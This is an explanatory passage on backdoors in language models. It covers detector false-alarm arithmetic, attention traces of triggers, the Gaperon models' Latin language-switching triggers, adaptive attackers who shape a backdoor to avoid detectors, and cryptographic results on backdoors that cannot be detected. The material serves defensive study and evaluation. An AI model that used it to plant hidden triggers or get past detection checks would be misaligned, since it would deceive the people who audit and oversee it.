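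A recent detector shows why catching more triggers hardly helps. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that write by filling in hidden words. Its detector, UNMASK, caught 99.3% of triggered inputs on average with a 5% false alarm rate, while the best defence adapted from other kinds of model caught 54.8%. The table applies these rates to the company's 100,000 emails.

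| Detector | Triggered emails caught | False alarms | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adapted defence | 55 | 4,995 | 91 |
| Catches 95%, flags 5% of clean emails | 95 | 4,995 | 53 |
| UNMASK | 99 | 4,995 | 50 |
| Catches 95%, flags 0.1% of clean emails | 95 | 100 | 1 |

Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% helps far more than catching the last few triggers. But a defender needs thousands of clean examples to measure such a low rate. With 1,000 clean emails, a detector at this rate would raise only one false alarm on average and could easily raise none.

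The company could also require two detectors to agree. If each catches 95% of triggered emails and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and their errors are independent, together they would catch 90 triggered emails and raise about 250 false alarms, or roughly three for each triggered email caught. Their errors are probably related, though, since an oddly written email may cause errors in both.

### Do backdoors leave unusual traces?

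Many detectors assume that a trigger causes unusual activity inside the model. Lyu found evidence for this in backdoored BERT-like classifiers, where the trigger takes over the attention that other words would receive. In one example, an attention head (a component that moves information between words) focused on "brilliant", but when the researchers added the trigger "entirely", it focused on that instead. Removing the affected heads made the model more accurate on triggered texts.

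This trace isn't a reliable warning sign, however. Even the models that Lyu trained to focus extra attention on the trigger looked similar to clean ones on several overall measures of attention. CUBE's clusters were also unreliable when Wu and colleagues applied it to a model that writes answers. On one dataset, the clusters had a negative silhouette score, which means that examples tended to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

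Two 2026 studies by the same five researchers examined backdoors planted during pretraining, using the Gaperon family of English and French language models. Gaperon's developers deliberately included harmless triggers. One is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that respond to the triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model on texts with fake Latin triggers, replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation became. They then identified the heads that matter when a model continues French or German text without a trigger.

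Between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, whereas two random lists of ten would share almost none. The trigger therefore seems to use parts of the model that already control its output language. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they have other ways to produce it.

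The second study appears to find the opposite. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position in the text. In much of the middle of the network, probes trained to distinguish French from English still classify the text as English, although corrupting the signal there disables the trigger. The final layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the trigger's effect.

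The main findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the network. The probes miss the signal most clearly in layers 17 to 26, while the strongest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30. The model could therefore represent the trigger's signal in an unusual form at first, then process it near the end with the components it uses for ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues also conclude that the last layer treats the signal like ordinary French, and they regard this as confirming the first study.

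Kulumba and colleagues write that no single component between layers 8 and 30 adds to the trigger's effect, but they measured a 22% contribution from the attention in layer 17. The first study also found useful heads in that range. The two studies' results may differ because one disrupted the trigger with fake Latin words and the other mainly with random noise. The claim that the signal travels separately from French is also uncertain, because the researchers couldn't find a stable direction for French in many of the middle layers.

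The second study shows that a probe for French could miss this trigger. A more general detector such as DAN might still detect it, since a signal that doesn't look like French may still look unusual. Neither study tested a detector, and a backdoor that runs harmful commands may work differently from one that changes the language.

Kulumba and colleagues also found that the trigger's three Latin words usually still work when reordered. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four of the other five orders at least 96%, and the reversed order 69.8%. A filter that blocked only the original phrase would therefore be easy to evade.

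### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker can choose a backdoor that lacks whatever a detector looks for. Yan and colleagues describe two common approaches. Some attackers train the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one, for example in its outputs. Others make the backdoor more sensitive to small changes in the trigger, so that a gradient-based search is less likely to find it.

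Such changes can weaken the attack, as they did when Shen, Liu and colleagues tested their trigger search, but they didn't weaken Khilar's adaptive attack. Testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it therefore overestimates how well it works. The size of the error depends on how much the attack relies on the trace the defence uses.

Weak and intensive training need even less preparation. The attacker changes only ordinary training settings and doesn't have to know which detector the victim will use.

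### Provably undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to backdoor a model so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query it can't distinguish it from the original. Their method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The backdoored model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. The attacker can create a new trigger for every input, so blocking one trigger doesn't block the others.

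They also constructed backdoors that a defender cannot detect even with access to all the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these constructions apply only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody tested them on a real architecture. Pretrained models have learned weights, which don't follow a known distribution of this kind. Later researchers extended the result to language models, but their method relies on a way of disguising programs that is still impractical.

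Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for networks with many layers. The weights of their backdoored and honestly trained models have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would give a detector very little advantage. The proof has three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input with random weights that never change.
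- The remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

This backdoor also keeps the model's output almost the same, whereas a trigger for a target label changes it. The attacker has a secret change z that can be added to any input x so that M(x + z) ≈ M(x), where M is the model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The result doesn't directly apply to BERT, whose first layer uses learned word embeddings instead of fixed random weights.

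Poisoned data give an attacker fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the attacker teaches this rule to a model through labelled examples, the same training can teach it to the defender. Kaneko writes the defender's copy as

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x)$$

where S is a set of inputs labelled as triggers or normal texts, Train(S) is the model that training on S produces, and B is 1 if the backdoor activates on x and 0 otherwise. A defender with as many examples as the attacker can run the same training and get an equally accurate copy. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker to install.

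Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers and two secret rules. One rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised it with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, but neither side's models did better than chance on new lists.

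The argument depends on the defender having a representative set of triggered examples, which most defenders lack. Kaneko tested one way to get them, using PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and checking the model's response to each. This worked well for triggers of one or two strings, but when the trigger required ten strings at once, most runs failed to recover the rule accurately with 10,000 examples.

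The result also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or carefully design the poisoned texts, so it does not cover attacks such as Wallace and colleagues' concealed poisoning. Kaneko also studies only how to reconstruct the rule, which is a different problem from detecting or removing a backdoor.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Some models that anyone can download contain textual backdoors, but in the clearest examples, researchers planted them for study. The Gaperon models are one case, and Lasnier and colleagues also cite Apertus, another openly released family pretrained with harmless triggers. These models are more realistic than a classifier trained on a few thousand poisoned reviews, because their developers planted the backdoors while training general-purpose models from scratch. They are evidence that a usable model can contain such a backdoor, but not that criminals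 have planted one.

Microsoft says it hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus, the neuron-editing technique. This is weak evidence about backdoors in general, because Lazarus is just one recent technique and a victim may mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error. The rate of one triggered email in 1,000 is also an assumption. If the real rate were one in a million, the detector that catches 95% of triggers and flags 5% of clean emails would raise more than 50,000 false alarms for each triggered email it caught.
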